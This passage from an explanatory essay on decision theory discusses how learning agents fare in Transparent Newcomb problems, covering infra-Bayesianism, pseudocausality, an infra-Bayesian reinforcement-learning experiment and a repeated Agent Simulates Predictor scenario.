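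A predictor that never errs, even about the agent's random experiments, creates a different problem. Whenever the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B full, the predictor leaves box B empty. The agent therefore never learns what two-boxing on a full box would pay, so its estimate of that payoff stays at its starting value, and its behaviour on seeing a full box depends on that value. If the estimate is below $1,000,000, a few experiments with one-boxing will teach the agent to one-box. If it is higher, the agent will remain inclined to two-box and will find box B empty in every round except when it experiments with one-boxing.

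One remedy is to let the learner rate policies instead of acts, as evolution does. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected payoff among those they consider. In Transparent Newcomb, the learner could try each of the four policies for a while and keep the one that earned the most. If the predictor is fallible but reasonably accurate, that would be the conformist's policy.

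This works for two observations, but 20 observations with two acts each give 1,048,576 policies. A learner that has to test each policy separately isn't using any structure in its environment. Bell and colleagues point to methods that estimate a policy's value from its description, though they say it isn't yet clear how practical these methods are.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is an attempt to give learners a better theory of such environments. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy traces the trouble with predictors to a more general problem, which is that a Bayesian learner has guarantees only if one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. An agent usually can't have a complete model of a world that contains something predicting its behaviour, because it could then look up the prediction and do the opposite.

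An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed. In Kosoy's example, the world produces an endless string of bits, and a hypothesis might specify only that every second bit is zero. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are zero. The agent has a prior over such hypotheses, as a Bayesian has over ordinary ones, but within each hypothesis it evaluates a policy by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set.

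*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how this leads to one-boxing. The hypothesis contains one version of the world for each policy the predictor might have foreseen, and an imagined opponent picks the version that is worst for the agent. If the agent contradicts a version's forecast, the branch disappears and the agent incurs no loss from it, so the opponent has no reason to pick that version.

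In ordinary Newcomb, the worst consistent result of one-boxing is $1,000,000, since a forecast of two-boxing would be contradictory. The worst consistent result of two-boxing is $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks like EDT with zero probability for wrong forecasts. That fairly describes ordinary Newcomb, but the two theories give different answers on other problems. EDT pays in a termite version of Evidential Blackmail and refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging, while the infra-Bayesian agent does the opposite in both. The complaint that the theory's designers built its results into its assumptions still has some merit, because they chose to make wrong forecasts disappear. They also add a way for an agent to learn that it lives in a world where forecasts are never wrong.

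### The full box that never appears

The method fails under Drescher's rule with an errorless predictor. The opponent can choose a version of the world in which the predictor expected the agent to two-box on seeing box B full, and therefore left the box empty. If the forecast is right about what the agent does with an empty box, the agent never does anything that contradicts it.

| Policy | Predictor expected one-boxing on full | Predictor expected two-boxing on full | Worst consistent result |
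|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | contradiction | $0 | $0 |

The conformist would get $1,000,000, because the real predictor would expect it to one-box when it sees a full box. But under the theory, the conformist's policy is worth only $1,000, the same as the two-boxer's. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore follow either policy, and it expects an empty box in both cases.

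The method succeeds if the predictor instead forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent's choice then tests the forecast. The rebel contradicts it by one-boxing, so the opponent can't use that version of the world, and the theory correctly values the rebel's policy at $1,001,000. Under Drescher's rule, the predictor forecasts the response to a full box, so a damaging forecast leaves the box empty and is never tested.

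The condition that fails is called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy that every worse policy differs from in at least one situation the worse policy meets. The two-boxer differs from the conformist only in its response to a full box, which the two-boxer never sees. The rebel likewise differs from the one-boxer only in its response to a full box, which the rebel never sees. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that, for pseudocausal problems, the best result according to the theory approaches the true best result as the agent gives more weight to future rounds. In the same limit, policies that are optimal according to the theory become optimal for the actual problem.

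Kosoy and Appel's original version made a contradiction infinitely rewarding instead of making it disappear. To represent Transparent Newcomb, they had to give supposedly impossible events an infinitesimal probability. An infinitesimal chance of contradicting the forecast in front of a full box, multiplied by an infinite reward, is enough to deter the opponent. This describes the problem consistently but gives a learner no evidence, because an event with infinitesimal probability won't occur however many rounds the learner plays.

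A small real error does help. Suppose the predictor still fills box B for everyone it expects to one-box on full, but also fills it with probability e for those it expects to two-box. In a single round, the conformist and the two-boxer are still tied. Over many rounds, a conformist facing the wrong forecast will eventually see a full box and contradict the forecast by taking only that box. The probability that this hasn't happened after n rounds is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that is about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 0.1% after 700. With enough rounds, the opponent does better to choose the right forecast. The conformist's policy then becomes the best one according to the theory, and its value approaches $1,000,000 a round.

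The error has to be of this kind. A predictor that only made the opposite mistake, leaving box B empty for some one-boxers, would still never show a full box to an agent it expected to two-box. The result is also about which policy is best over many rounds, given a hypothesis that already describes the predictor. It doesn't supply an efficient algorithm for finding that policy.

Kosoy has leaned towards the view that we shouldn't expect a learner to succeed when the predictor never errs. A learner that observes something its hypothesis rules out should discard the hypothesis, whereas an updateless agent would stick to its plan. She therefore suggested counting only pseudocausal problems as fair. A critic replied that a learning agent should find a way to solve the others too. Kosoy suspected that this was impossible in general, though she later noted that an agent using a successor theory,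 infra-Bayesian physicalism, would one-box in a repeated version of the problem.

Her reason is more than a wish to exclude awkward cases, because the two-boxer does lack the evidence it would need. But the argument against expecting success applies only to agents that must learn the filling rule from their own rounds. An agent that starts with the rule in its prior, perhaps because someone has explained it, can work out the conformist's value without ever seeing a full box.

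### An experiment with closed boxes

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. One of their experiments uses ordinary Newcomb with a closed box, where box A holds $1 and box B holds $10 or nothing.

The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing from a list of candidates. The predictor reads p and, if its accuracy is a, forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a). At a = 1, it forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes. At a = 0.5, it ignores the agent. The expected payoff is:

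$10 × [p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + $1 × (1 − p)

Raising p increases this payoff when a is above 0.55 and reduces it when a is below that. At 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. Aryal and colleagues varied the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, two-boxing below the threshold and one-boxing above it. The best payoff is $6 when the predictor guesses at random and $10 when it is perfect.

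This is a useful check that the program evaluates policies correctly, but it isn't evidence that an agent can learn to one-box. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues say there is nothing to learn. Planning for the worst case also seems to make no difference, because the environment is fully specified. They add that EDT also one-boxes here, but for the wrong reason. The experiment can't show that EDT's reason is wrong, because both agents would earn the same money. Their program handles only problems without changing states, so it would need an extension before it could respond differently to full and empty glass boxes.

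In another of their experiments, the agent does learn, and the results show that worst-case planning can reduce expected reward. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and in some worlds the one that usually gives more reward carries a risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were, its median regret (the expected reward it missed) was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

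### Learning to be predictable

A learner might also learn to one-box in a repeated version of Agent Simulates Predictor. In an online discussion of such learners, one participant sketched a predictor that simulates the agent at the start of each round. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough compute to simulate. Otherwise, the predictor may assume that the agent two-boxes.

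The agent can then learn the partial hypothesis that box B will be full if it runs no programs that need a lot of computation and one-boxes. This hypothesis guarantees $1,000,000 a round without describing anything else about the predictor. The agent could also learn exactly how the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's internal state. But that hypothesis doesn't specify what state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only $1,000.

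The other participant objected that this relies on future rounds. If the predictor starts with a fixed guess and learns only from the agent's record, an agent that cares little about the future has good reason to two-box now. An agent that knows it is in the last round will also two-box, and if the predictor can foresee this, the incentive to one-box may disappear in earlier rounds too. The first participant replied that a learner has to care about the future, because otherwise it has no time to learn.
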